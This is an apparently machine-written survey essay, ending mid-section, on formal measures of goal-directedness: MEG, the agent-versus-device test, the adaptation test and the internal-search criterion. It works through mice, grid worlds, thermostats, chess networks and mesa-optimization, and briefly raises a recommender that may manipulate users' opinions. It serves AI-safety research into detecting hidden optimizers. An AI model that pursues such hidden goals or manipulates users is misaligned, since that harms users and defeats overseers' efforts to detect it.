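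A common way to model an imperfect agent gives each action a probability proportional to e^(β × utility), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the value of the cheese would make a perfect mouse appear more goal-directed, because its average log probability would rise from −0.13 to −0.018. MEG searches over every value of β, so the units of utility don't affect the result.

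The maximum score grows with the number of decisions. Ten choices between two options allow a score of up to 6.9 nats, so a score may be high only because the task was long.

β can also be negative, which has a stranger consequence. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 nats for wanting it, exactly as much as one that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this on the grounds that they are measuring how unlikely it is that a system's performance was an accident, and avoiding cheese so reliably is no accident. They point out that anyone who disagrees can give a minus sign to systems that do worse than chance.

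If nobody knows what the system might want, the analyst can search a whole class of utility functions and keep the highest score. If the class is broad enough, this brings back the problem of goals that fit anything, because any deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of taking the actions it takes. MEG avoids this by letting the analyst define goals over variables other than the actions, such as where the mouse ends up. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative, but MEG doesn't do this.

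The search also can't separate final goals from the steps toward them. If a system's choices affect one variable only through another, it scores at least as high for the nearer variable as for the farther one. This helps in practice, because anything that is goal-directed about next week must also look goal-directed about tomorrow, which is easier to check.

### MEG on the edge of a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions of MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. There is a cliff along the top row, and a wind sometimes pushes the system one square upward. The system gets 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for landing on a cliff square and loses 1 for landing on any other square.

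One experiment widened the goal from one square to four and measured a policy that was optimal for each width. The score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9. A wide target is easier to hit by accident, so hitting it is weaker evidence of a goal. When a neural network instead searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest part of the wide goal, so it looked like a system whose goal was only those squares.

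With the narrowest goal, the search found a score of 34.3, below the 37.8 for the true goal. If the class of utility functions includes the true one, the best function in the class must score at least as high, so the search must have missed it. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their method can only guarantee a lower bound.

Their other experiment used policies that made errors at a fixed rate. With an error rate of 10%, the score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 2.4, probably because of how MEG models mistakes. MEG assumes that a goal-directed system makes minor mistakes more often than serious ones, but these policies were just as likely to err next to the cliff as anywhere else. The agent-versus-device test assumes that errors are equally likely whatever their consequences, so it would probably have penalized these policies less.

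### Beating a rule or beating chance

The circling triangle shows how the comparison affects the score. Suppose each circle took four moves around a block of four squares in open space, and the proposed goal is to stay inside the block. At each step, two of the four possible moves keep the triangle inside, so the goal gives the actual move a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/4 by chance. Over 25 moves, this gives a MEG score of about 17 nats, half the maximum.

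We can add the same goal to the agent-versus-device test as a fifth goal, with the same weight as the balloons. This shortens the agent description from 37.48 nats to about 22, but the device description takes only 18, so the odds still favor a device by roughly 65 to 1. The two tests still disagree, even though they now consider the same goal and the same moves. The goal predicts the triangle's moves much better than chance, but the rule predicts them even better.

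MEG can also miss a pattern that has nothing to do with the goal. For example, a mouse might always go to the cheese when the cheese is on the left, but only 60% of the time when it is on the right. The mouse finds the cheese 80% of the time overall, so it scores the same 0.19 nats as before. A rule that describes how the mouse behaves on each side beats chance by 0.36 nats. The agent-versus-device test could credit a rule for capturing this difference, but MEG's score can't reflect it.

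Which comparison is better depends on the question. To find out whether a goal adds anything to a mechanical description, a test has to compare the goal with the rules. But if a short enough rule predicts what a system does, that test may reject the system even though it reliably achieves its supposed goal. MEG would count it as goal-directed, along with many systems that can be described without mentioning a goal.

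The tests also differ in how they treat complicated goals. In the agent-versus-device test, adding goals to the list gives each one less weight, and the general version also penalizes goals that take longer to describe. MEG uses the best-fitting utility function in a class and has no penalty for the size of the class, so adding functions to the class can raise the score but never lower it.

### Ability, sparse rewards and other revisions

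Both tests can mistake a lack of skill for a lack of purpose. Tom Everitt, a co-author of MEG, later helped to develop a measure that tries to separate the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance if the system fully used its abilities − random performance)

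In one of their tasks, a language model has to choose two blocks to build the tallest possible tower. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but every measurement is noisy. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, so a random pair averages 15 cm. If a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17 cm but its towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow. A model that does worse than random gets a negative score, which it would not get under MEG.

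Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing the parts of the task separately. Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, often because they stopped measuring too soon. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The measure works only if an experimenter can divide a task into parts and test them separately, which is harder for most of the tasks people worry about than for building towers.

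Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, combine elements of both older tests. They calculate the probability of getting a policy if you choose a reward function at random and solve for a nearly optimal policy, then divide it by the probability of getting the same policy if you choose a policy at random. Their test uses chance as the baseline, as MEG does, but averages over goals, as the agent-versus-device test does. A stricter version uses sparse rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere, because a system usually has to plan ahead to collect them.

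Calculating these probabilities directly is hard, so Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to estimate the ratio. In small artificial environments with ten states, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed where it was. They also trained copies of the language model Llama 2 on math problems, with feedback on either one word-fragment or all of them. A classifier could use the copies' internal activity to tell them apart, even on a different set of problems. The kind of training therefore leaves traces, but the experiment doesn't settle whether those traces have anything to do with pursuing a goal.

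### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. In one of their weaker counterexamples to MEG, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes, so purposeful behavior looks the same as random behavior. Rajcic and Søgaard aren't sure that MEG can handle this, but it can if the utility depends only on whether the mouse falls in. Every policy then gets the same utility, so the most random one picks each move with equal probability, and the score is zero.

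Their point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger, and the same run through a maze can fit all three. The choice matters, because widening the goal in CliffWorld roughly halved the score. In another of their examples, two mice each decide where to go partly by guessing what the other will do. MEG assumes a single system in surroundings that don't reason about it, and methods that allow for several such systems quickly require too much computation to be practical.

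Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property of the system alone. Orseau and colleagues would probably not object, since they called their own definition of agency relative.

An observer has to guess a system's beliefs as well as its goal. Levine (2026) notes in the survey *Math for AI safety* that the same behavior fits many combinations of the two. The mouse that always runs from the cheese may dislike it, or may want it but be wrong about where it is. In their experiments, both tests calculate the best actions from how the environment actually behaves, so a system with false beliefs can look as if it has a different goal or none.

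Looking inside the system can reduce this ambiguity. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had a language model navigate grids and compared its moves with the best ones. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. From its behavior alone, one might say the model partly wanted the key. The researchers also decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity and found that its moves were broadly consistent with that map. They could therefore judge its choices by the layout it seemed to represent as well as by the true one.

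MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures how well a goal predicts a system's behavior only in the conditions the system actually meets. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to spend their time in different places. A goal may also predict behavior well only because it coincides with another goal. In a maze where every door is red, for example, heading for doors coincides with heading for red things. Observing more behavior of the same kind wouldn't tell the two goals apart, but MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the system's surroundings and seeing which goal still predicts its behavior may.

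## Tests that change cause and effect or look inside

Under the adaptation test from Kenton and colleagues, an agent has to adapt its policy when a change in its surroundings gives its actions different effects. A firm sets the price it expects to be most profitable, so it would choose another if it learned that its customers were more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

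Kenton and colleagues think this avoids two weaknesses of the agent-versus-device test. When a system makes a single choice between two options, any behavior already has a short description, so citing a goal can't shorten it. And a test based only on what a system actually does may count a lucky fit, like the rock's, as a purpose.

### The mouse on the ice

In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the mouse has to choose without seeing it. If the mouse chooses right, then:

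probability of getting the cheese = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Choosing left gives 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right.

The model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position and its reward. Each also has a mechanism variable, which describes how its value is determined. The mechanism variable is the mouse's rule for choosing in the case of the choice, p for the position and q for the reward.

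The experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed and checks whether the mouse's rule changes. If q drops to 0.1, going left gives the 70% chance, so the mouse should switch. It should also switch if p drops to 0.25, because the ice then usually carries it the wrong way. The change has to be large enough to make the other direction better. With q at 0.6, going right still gives a 55% chance, so even a perfectly rational mouse would keep its rule.

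The mouse responds to both p and q, but it cares about the ice only because of the cheese. The experimenter shows this by making the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to p, so the test treats its position as a means and the reward as its goal.

The experimenter also stops the mouse's choice from affecting its position. A mouse that was choosing in order to get the cheese should now ignore changes in q. If a smell still made the mouse turn toward the cheese by reflex, the turn would not count as a decision under this test.

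### Before or after the mouse has learned

Suppose the mouse plays this game every day and learns only from earlier days. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left on most days, the mouse can learn this and adopt a new policy. This is a pre-policy intervention, meaning the change is in place before the mouse chooses its policy.

If the experimenter instead waits until the mouse has settled on going right, then moves the cheese to the left for one day without warning, the mouse will go right as usual. It will get the cheese only if it slips, which happens 25% of the time. A post-policy intervention like this can't show whether the mouse would adapt, because the mouse had no chance to. People would fail too, just as a commuter who hasn't heard that the train is cancelled still walks to the station.

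The adaptation test therefore requires changing the mechanisms before the policy is set. This makes it slow, because the experimenter has to let learning finish after every change, and Kenton and colleagues note that complete precision would take infinitely many games. As with the thermostat and its designers, the result also depends on whether the system being tested includes whatever does the learning.

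### Who decides what a mechanism is

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, their procedure recovers the correct diagram of who decides what, and for which goal. One assumption is that only decisions have mechanisms that adapt in the way described above. The proof therefore shows that experiments can find agents that adapt in this way, if the other assumptions also hold. It can't show that adaptation is what makes something an agent, because it assumes that. When a person and a robot share a goal, one of those other assumptions fails, and the procedure merges them into a single agent.

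The test can still expose mistakes in safety arguments. Some researchers had proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues ask whether the recommender's policy would change if content affected people's opinions differently. It would if the user model is based on past clicks, as is common, so the recommender may still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

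MacDermott and colleagues object that the theory never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. One analyst can draw their example of the mouse in the corridor as an ordinary causal chain, in which the cheese's location affects the mouse's move and both affect whether the mouse gets the cheese. Another analyst can draw essentially the same model but mark some variables as mechanisms. The procedure finds an agent only in the second drawing, whereas MEG gives both the same score.

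Repeated trials offer a partial way to distinguish mechanisms, which the experimenter sets for all trials, from ordinary events, which the experimenter sets for one trial. This works for a mouse in a laboratory, but the distinction is less clear for a system that runs only once.

Kenton and colleagues show that the labels depend on which variables the model includes. Their example uses a blueprint, the thermometer somebody builds from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision, a correct reading is the goal, and the thermometer is only a step between them. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because people would have built a different one for a different temperature scale. If it leaves out the reading instead, the thermometer becomes the goal. Kenton and colleagues find all of these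 descriptions reasonable. They are reasonable as descriptions of the design process, but they don't establish whether the thermometer itself is an agent.

### The case for looking inside

The internal-search criterion classifies a system by the algorithm it runs, so it doesn't require experiments. Daniel Filan argued in 2018 for defining optimizers by their internal details, and Hubinger and colleagues adopted the internal-search criterion in 2019. Filan wanted a test that works from source code because one purpose of a definition is to help people avoid running optimizers by accident. He also objected to defining an optimizer as something people can predict by assuming it pursues an objective but can't usefully predict mechanically. Anyone with a program's source code can compute its behavior mechanically, so the program would no longer count as an optimizer under that definition.

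All the tests described so far require outcomes, behavior or experiments, which is a drawback when someone needs to check a program before running it. Filan's other objection is weaker against more recent tests. MEG compares a goal with chance, so its score stays the same when someone reads the source code. The general version of the agent-versus-device test does compare goals with programs, but it penalizes long programs, whether or not anyone can run them. Filan's further worry does apply to that test. If a program falls short of its goal in complicated ways that its code captures exactly, the code could be the better description even though the program still seems to be optimizing.

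Hubinger gave another reason in an interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021). Two networks may behave identically in training, one by searching and the other by following a set of heuristics, but behave differently in new situations. Filan replied that training selects networks mostly for their behavior, so their behavior might be easier to predict than their contents. Hubinger answered that when two networks behave the same in training, which one training produces depends on other biases of the training method, such as a preference for simple networks. Working out which network those biases favor requires knowing what an optimizer looks like inside.

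Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Training can apply P bits of optimization power, which it must divide among N situations that each need a different policy. It can also spend f(x) of those bits on building a search that contributes x bits in whatever situation it meets. The total for each situation is then:

(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 situations, the best search contributes 5 bits and raises the total from 100 to 102.5. With 40 situations, the best search contributes 20 bits and raises the total from 25 to 35. So training in more varied environments may favor networks that search. The model leaves out a lot, but even setting it up requires saying what happens inside an optimizer.

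### What counts as a search with an objective

The criterion can be hard to apply. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* points out that one could say an attention layer in a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, searches because it scans many inputs and gives them different weights. The essay calls this an unhelpful way to think about transformers, though the layer may technically meet the criterion.

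Finding the objective can be just as difficult. Flint's program for finding the square root of two calculates the slope of a function but never the function's value. The function itself appears nowhere in the code, but it would be odd to conclude from this that the program isn't optimizing. Under a looser rule, an objective would count if someone could work it out from the code without simulating the whole run.

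Labels in the code can also mislead. Filan described to Hubinger a maze program that finds the shortest path by using a variable called "my_maximizer" to minimize another called "my_utility", which stands for the path's length. Hubinger said that the program's real objective is the negative of the labeled one, because of what the code does. Filan pointed out that optimizers are often imperfect, so an analyst seems to have to either trust the labels or infer the objective from whatever the program ends up optimizing. Hubinger replied that the criterion applies only to systems with a fairly coherent search and objective, and that many systems have neither.

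Filan asked whether he still counted as an optimizer when he jumped at a loud noise or followed a plan made earlier. Hubinger thought humans qualify, because they clearly search and plan at least some of the time, but he didn't consider them a central example.

### The same moves with and without search

Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. One program could search all possible continuations before each move, while another could look up the same moves in a table. No test based on their moves could tell them apart, but only the program that searches meets the internal-search criterion.

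Neither program passes the adaptation test. If someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses, both programs will keep trying to get three in a row, because the old rules are built into them. A version that reads the rules before each game and then searches would adapt. So a system can search without being an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

With neural networks, it is harder to tell whether there is a search at all. Hubinger guessed that OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, was mostly a collection of heuristics, though it clearly seemed to be trying to win. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero provides better evidence. It normally combines a neural network with a tree search written by programmers, but the network can also choose moves alone. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025),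 the network reached ratings of about 2,100 to 2,300 on the chess site Lichess without the tree search.

The code for this chess network contains no search, but Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the network had learned to look ahead. In positions with a single best line of play by the network's evaluation, they could predict the best move two turns later from its internal activity with 92% accuracy. Changing the activity on squares involved in future moves also had an unusually large effect on the move the network chose. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considered several lines of play.

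Considering several lines is closer to search than following one, but Hubinger and colleagues also require the system to score its options by an objective represented inside it. Reading the code can't show whether the network does this, because any search it does is in its learned weights. Filan hoped to check the source code, but for such systems researchers would have to interpret millions of numbers, which is much harder.

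Finding the algorithm may not be enough to predict behavior either. Sandmann and colleagues checked which move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move appeared partway through, but the network ended up choosing another. Look-ahead was still working in these positions, and a separate output that estimates the chance of winning rated the correct move higher in 97% of them. The later layers seem to have shifted the choice toward safer play. When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from safer play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

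### Whether a better definition exists

Reviewing his own essay later, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed an adequate definition of this kind, though he still thought agency was a mechanical fact about a system. Hubinger and colleagues had also admitted that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and they were unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent pursuit of an objective. Leela's network solved some puzzles and then got them wrong, which is a reason to doubt that search is sufficient.

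Research from 2025 and 2026 doesn't seem to have filled the gap. The Leela studies examine one network in a game with known rules and checkable answers, and they don't provide a general rule for recognizing an optimizer from its weights. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) does propose a general measure. It defines an ideal agent that balances curiosity against control over its surroundings, and scores other systems by how close they come to that ideal. But it is unclear why a network that searches only for something unrelated to curiosity or control should score highly.

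MacDermott and colleagues hope to combine the two approaches by extending MEG to goals defined over a network's internal activity. This would use information from inside the network without first having to define search, though someone would still have to run the test.

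## Thermostats and other feedback controllers

A thermostat's switching changes the room's temperature, which the thermostat measures again and compares with the setting on its dial (the set point). Engineers call this loop negative feedback because the response opposes the error, which is the difference between the measured temperature and the set point. The idea is older than electric heating. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, begins with a 1624 letter about the inventor Cornelis Drebbel, who claimed to have built a furnace that would keep its fire at any chosen temperature.

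We can run all the tests on a small model. Suppose a thermostat set to 20 °C has two readings, cold and hot, and two actions, heater on and heater off. The temperature outside is 5 °C. The room cools by a tenth of the difference between the inside and outside temperatures an hour, and the heater adds 3 degrees an hour when it is on. If the heater never switched off, the room would settle at 35 °C, where it loses heat as fast as the heater adds it. We can compare the working thermostat with three faulty ones.

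| Thermostat | After a cold reading | After a hot reading | Where the room ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | heater on | heater off | about 20 °C |
| Stuck on | heater on | heater on | 35 °C |
| Wired backwards | heater off | heater on | 5 °C or 35 °C, depending on where it starts |
| Wires cut | heater stays off | heater stays off | 5 °C |

### Where the room ends up

Suppose that, without the thermostat, the room would be equally likely to fall into any of 16 temperature bands, only one of which is comfortable. The room would then have a 1/16 chance of being comfortable, so by Yudkowsky's measure a thermostat that keeps it in that band scores 4 bits. On a mild day, when the room would be comfortable half the time anyway, the thermostat scores 1 bit. If someone would otherwise have watched a thermometer and switched the heater by hand to keep the room comfortable, the thermostat scores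 0, although it does the same work.

Flint's definition applies to the thermostat and the room together. From 10 °C, the room warms to 20 °C in about five hours, and from 30 °C it cools to 20 °C in about the same time. If someone opens a window and triples the heat loss, the room drops toward 15 °C, but it returns to 20 °C within about three hours of the window closing. If the outside temperature is below −10 °C, the room can't reach 20 °C even with the heater always on. If it is above 20 °C outside, the thermostat can't cool the room to 20 °C.

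The room with the stuck heater also converges on one temperature, 35 °C, from any starting point, so convergence alone doesn't distinguish a working thermostat from a broken one. But the two rooms respond differently to cold weather. If the outside temperature falls by 10 degrees, the room with the stuck heater ends up 10 degrees colder, while the working thermostat runs its heater for longer and keeps its room at 20 °C.

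In 1917, the philosopher Perry used the thermostat to make much the same distinction in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*. Many things tend toward an equilibrium, but far fewer tend to maintain one. A candle flame regains its shape after a gust of wind only because the gust has stopped, and the flame does nothing to counteract it. In a house with a thermostat, a change in temperature triggers a response that offsets it.

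The thermostat's target is also easy to change. Turning the dial from 20 to 18 makes the room settle at 18 °C just as reliably. In the room where the heater is stuck on, lowering the temperature by the same two degrees would take a weaker heater or thinner walls.

### How well comfort predicts the switching

Suppose the goal is comfort, and cold and hot readings are equally common. Heating is the better action after a cold reading, and not heating is better after a hot one. The working thermostat always takes the better action, so its MEG is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per decision. The stuck thermostat is right half the time, the same as random switching, so its MEG is 0. The thermostat with cut wires can't affect the room, so its MEG is 0 however it switches.

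The thermostat wired backwards is always wrong, so it also scores 0.69, or −0.69 in the signed version that MacDermott and colleagues mention. The negative score fits common sense better if the thermostat controls a heater, but the same wiring would be correct for an air conditioner.

The stuck thermostat's score depends on the weather. If 80% of the readings are cold, it is right 80% of the time and scores 0.19. In a real room, the stuck heater soon makes all the readings hot. Leaving it on is then always wrong, and the unsigned score rises to 0.69. An experimenter can avoid both problems by feeding the thermostat equal numbers of cold and hot readings instead of watching it in its own room.

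In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the AI researcher McCarthy (1979) describes a slightly more realistic thermostat. It switches the heat on one degree below the set point and off one degree above it, and leaves the heat as it is in between. If every temperature in that range is equally comfortable, the goal favors neither action there, so those decisions add nothing to the MEG score. A thermostat that keeps the room in the range for 90% of its readings averages only 0.07 nats per decision, because it controls the temperature so well that few of its decisions give evidence of its goal.

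### On the edge between agent and device

Orseau and colleagues cite Dennett's view that a thermostat is the simplest artifact that can sustain the intentional stance. They consider it a borderline case because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. They don't calculate the odds for a thermostat, but we can with the formulas they used in the grid world.

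Suppose an observer sees ten cold readings and ten hot ones, and the thermostat responds correctly to all of them. A device description has to learn separately what the thermostat does after each kind of reading. Ten identical responses to one kind of reading have a probability of 1/11, so:

device likelihood = 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121

An agent description has to learn only how often the thermostat acts on its goal. If the goal is comfort, 20 correct actions out of 20 have a probability of 1/21. The opposite goal, discomfort, fits equally well, because the test allows an error rate of 100%, and a system that fails at discomfort every time behaves just like one that succeeds at comfort. Suppose there are G equally weighted candidate goals, and all the others, such as burning as little fuel as possible, fit too badly to matter. Then:

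agent likelihood = 2/G × 1/21

The probability that the thermostat is an agent is 51.2% with 11 candidate goals and 49.0% with 12. Adding one goal to the observer's list can therefore change the verdict, even if that goal has nothing to do with thermostats.

Watching for longer favors the agent description only because the device description allows a different error rate for each reading. After 100 correct responses to each reading, the agent description stays ahead with up to 101 candidate goals, and with 11 goals its probability is 90%. With two readings and two actions, there are four fixed rules: heat when cold, heat when hot, always heat and never heat. If each rule has the same error rate for both readings, the device likelihood becomes 2/4 × 1/21. The break-even point is then four goals, however long the observer watches. This supports the objection Kenton and colleagues raise about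 systems with very few possible behaviors.

With McCarthy's version of the thermostat, the result depends on how much detail the observer puts into the goal. Suppose we add ten readings inside the two-degree range, five with the heater already on and five with it off. A rule that uses the heater's current state soon comes to predict that the thermostat will leave the heater as it is, and gives these ten actions a probability of 1/36. The goal of comfort predicts each action no better than chance, which gives a probability of 1/1,024, so the odds move further toward the device, by a factor of 28. If the goal is to stay comfortable without wearing out the switch, it predicts every action, and the odds move toward the agent by a factor of 24.

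### A heater that cools

For the adaptation test, suppose the altered heater removes 3 degrees an hour when it is on. The working thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold. With 5 °C outside, the room's temperature approaches −25 °C wherever it starts, so the thermostat fails the test.

Whether a thermostat adapts depends on what counts as adaptation. Abel and colleagues point out that one can count any change in a system's output, or only a change in its rule. A thermostat's output changes with the temperature but its rule never does, so it adapts only in the looser sense. Kenton and colleagues need the stricter sense, because the looser one would include everything that reacts to anything.

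MEG can show the same failure if the analyst calculates it both before and after the change. In the altered room, the thermostat does the wrong thing every time, so it still scores 0.69, or −0.69 in the signed version. A system that had adapted would score 0.69 in both rooms. The signed version therefore agrees with Kenton and colleagues' test about what the thermostat does in each room. The two tests conflict because MEG scores only the room the thermostat is in, while Kenton and colleagues' test also counts what it would do in the altered room, even if that room never exists.

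A thermostat could pass this version of the adaptation test with a few extra parts. It might check after ten minutes whether switching on had made the room warmer or colder, and reverse its rule if the room was colder. It would still have only one thing to learn, so passing the test doesn't require anything close to a mind.

The result is clearer under the internal-search criterion. The position of the dial arguably represents an objective, but nothing in the thermostat goes through options and scores them, so it isn't an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Some modern building controllers do search, using a model of the building to predict the effects of several heating schedules and choose the best one. If the model still treated the altered heater as a source of heat, such a controller would still search, but the schedule it chose would make the room colder.

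### Crediting the designers

Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent. They admit that having to include a system's creation process may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight. They argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

A rock that blocks a pipe fits it by chance, but a thermostat suits its heater because its designer thought about what heaters do. A full explanation of why the thermostat heats a cold room and not a hot one has to mention that designer.

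But the designers would pass the test without the thermostat. They would also pass it together with a clock, since they would have built the clock differently if days were longer. Testing the larger system therefore can't show what a thermostat has that a clock lacks. The result also depends on how the thermostat came to exist. Perry called it "accidental" that human beings had designed automatic heating plants, and saw no reason why such mechanisms couldn't have arisen in nature. If one thermostat came from a factory and an identical one formed by chance, they would switch at the same moments and keep identical rooms equally warm, but only the first would have designers who could have adapted.

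Crediting the designers answers the question of whether the thermostat's rule exists because of the rule's effects, which is mostly separate from whether the thermostat is an agent. The question about the rule's origin matters most while the process that created the rule is still running. If a manufacturer updates its thermostats over the internet, a change to the heaters may soon lead to a change in the rule, so someone predicting next year's behavior should take the manufacturer into account. If the manufacturer went out of business decades ago, its designers' ability to adapt no longer helps predict what the thermostat will do.

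Perry's standard for purpose was close to the adaptation test. A thermostat responds to the temperature by following a fixed rule, which keeps the temperature steady. Perry argued that a system responds *because of* a result only if it responds when doing so leads to that result and not otherwise. Perry did not think it absurd to call the thermostat's set temperature "good" for the heating plant, but preferred to keep such words for behavior that can be modified.

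### Purpose as feedback

The best-known argument for treating feedback as purpose came a quarter of a century later, in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified behavior from the outside, regardless of what a thing is made of. They called active behavior purposeful if one can interpret it as directed toward a goal, and said that all such behavior may be considered to require negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the action. They weren't entirely consistent, since they also listed purposeful actions that are too fast to correct, such as a snake's strike at a frog.

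Rosenblueth and colleagues' essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict the position of enemy aircraft for anti-aircraft gunners, as Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. Their main example of a purposeful machine was a target-seeking torpedo. A clock didn't qualify, although its makers had a purpose, because its movement isn't directed toward a final condition. A gun didn't qualify either, since someone can fire it at random. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore left out the designers' purposes, which Kenton and colleagues later brought back.

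On Rosenblueth and colleagues' account, a thermostat and its furnace together are purposeful, but the thermostat alone may not be. Only active behavior, in which the object supplies the energy, can be purposeful. They classed an object that merely controls energy outside itself, such as a soaring bird, as passive. A wall thermostat controls the furnace's energy in much the same way.

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Taylor (1950) objected to how Rosenblueth and colleagues defined behavior and goals. They defined behavior as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, so a motionless object among moving ones would be behaving. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a "definite correlation" with something else, but did not say what a correlation was. Taylor noted that the word ordinarily means only that two things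 stand in some relation to each other. That meaning is broad enough to cover a room with a stuck heater, which settles at exactly 30 degrees above the temperature outside. Only the requirement of feedback keeps that temperature difference from being the room's goal. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their paper. They gave the example, also quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behavior whether a human being or a set of mechanical sensors and controls was driving. It may make no difference to someone trying to predict the car's next turn.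 But the example is easy to accept partly because everyone knows what a murderous driver would want, which is close to Taylor's worry.

### What a thermostat believes

McCarthy went further than Rosenblueth and colleagues and argued that it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat, though he admitted that he said so partly to provoke. In his account, a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and its only goal is for the room to be OK. It has no beliefs about anything else, even whether the heat is on. It doesn't need to understand the concept of "too cold", because the structure of that phrase belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's.

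He accepted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand how a simple thermostat works. They were more useful when the upstairs of his own house got too hot. He asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken, because the fault was a stuck valve that kept the control system from turning off the hot water. Ascribing beliefs to the thermostats gave him a short list of faults to check before he had to open anything.

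For the same reason, McCarthy wanted to say that a thermostat with cut wires still knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so may help someone repair it. The tests based on goals give the opposite result. MEG is zero, and in the agent-versus-device test, the goal of comfort no longer favors either action. An agent with that goal would therefore make 20 correct clicks of the switch with a probability of about one in a million, compared with 1/121 for a device, so the odds in favor of a device are nearly 9,000 to one. These results don't directly contradict McCarthy, because the tests measure whether the thermostat pursues a goal, while he was asking what information it has.

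He also noticed that the beliefs vary less than the mechanisms. One thermostat may measure temperature with a metal strip that bends and another with an electronic sensor, but the same three beliefs describe both. Bennett requires that a goal unify behaviors that no single mechanism explains. A single thermostat doesn't meet this requirement, because one switch accounts for everything it does. Thermostats as a class come closer, since they all keep rooms at a set temperature but use different mechanisms to do it.

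Researchers still use the thermostat to define what they mean by agency. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* requires an agent to build a model of the world, use it to compare possible actions and reliably take the best one. It calls thermostats "agent-like" only in a broad and metaphorical sense. The paper justifies requiring a model partly by arguing that a table of the right action for every situation would be too large for a realistic agent to store. That is true in most environments, but a thermostat's table needs only two entries, so it can do its job perfectly without any of the abilities the paper requires.

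*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* credits Rosenblueth and colleagues with showing how a machine could have a purpose, but finds feedback insufficient for a different reason. Feedback explains how a system pursues a target once that target is active, but not how one of several possible targets comes to matter. In a house, the person who turns the dial decides which temperature matters. A thermostat that lowered its own set point when everyone went out would make a small part of that decision, but only by following another rule that somebody had given it.

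## Bottle caps and other objects that only constrain

Unlike a thermostat, a bottle cap measures nothing and responds to nothing. In 2018, Filan used it as a counterexample to a family of definitions under which a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is achieved much better than it would be with the system absent or doing something random. If a water bottle's cap were missing or loose, or had a hole in it, the water would probably evaporate or spill. The cap keeps the water in far more reliably, so it counts as an optimizer under these definitions. Filan thought this was wrong, because the cap is just a rigid object and whoever designed it did the optimizing. He credited the example to the AI researcher Abram Demski, who came up with it in a conversation about the idea.

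### Ten molecules

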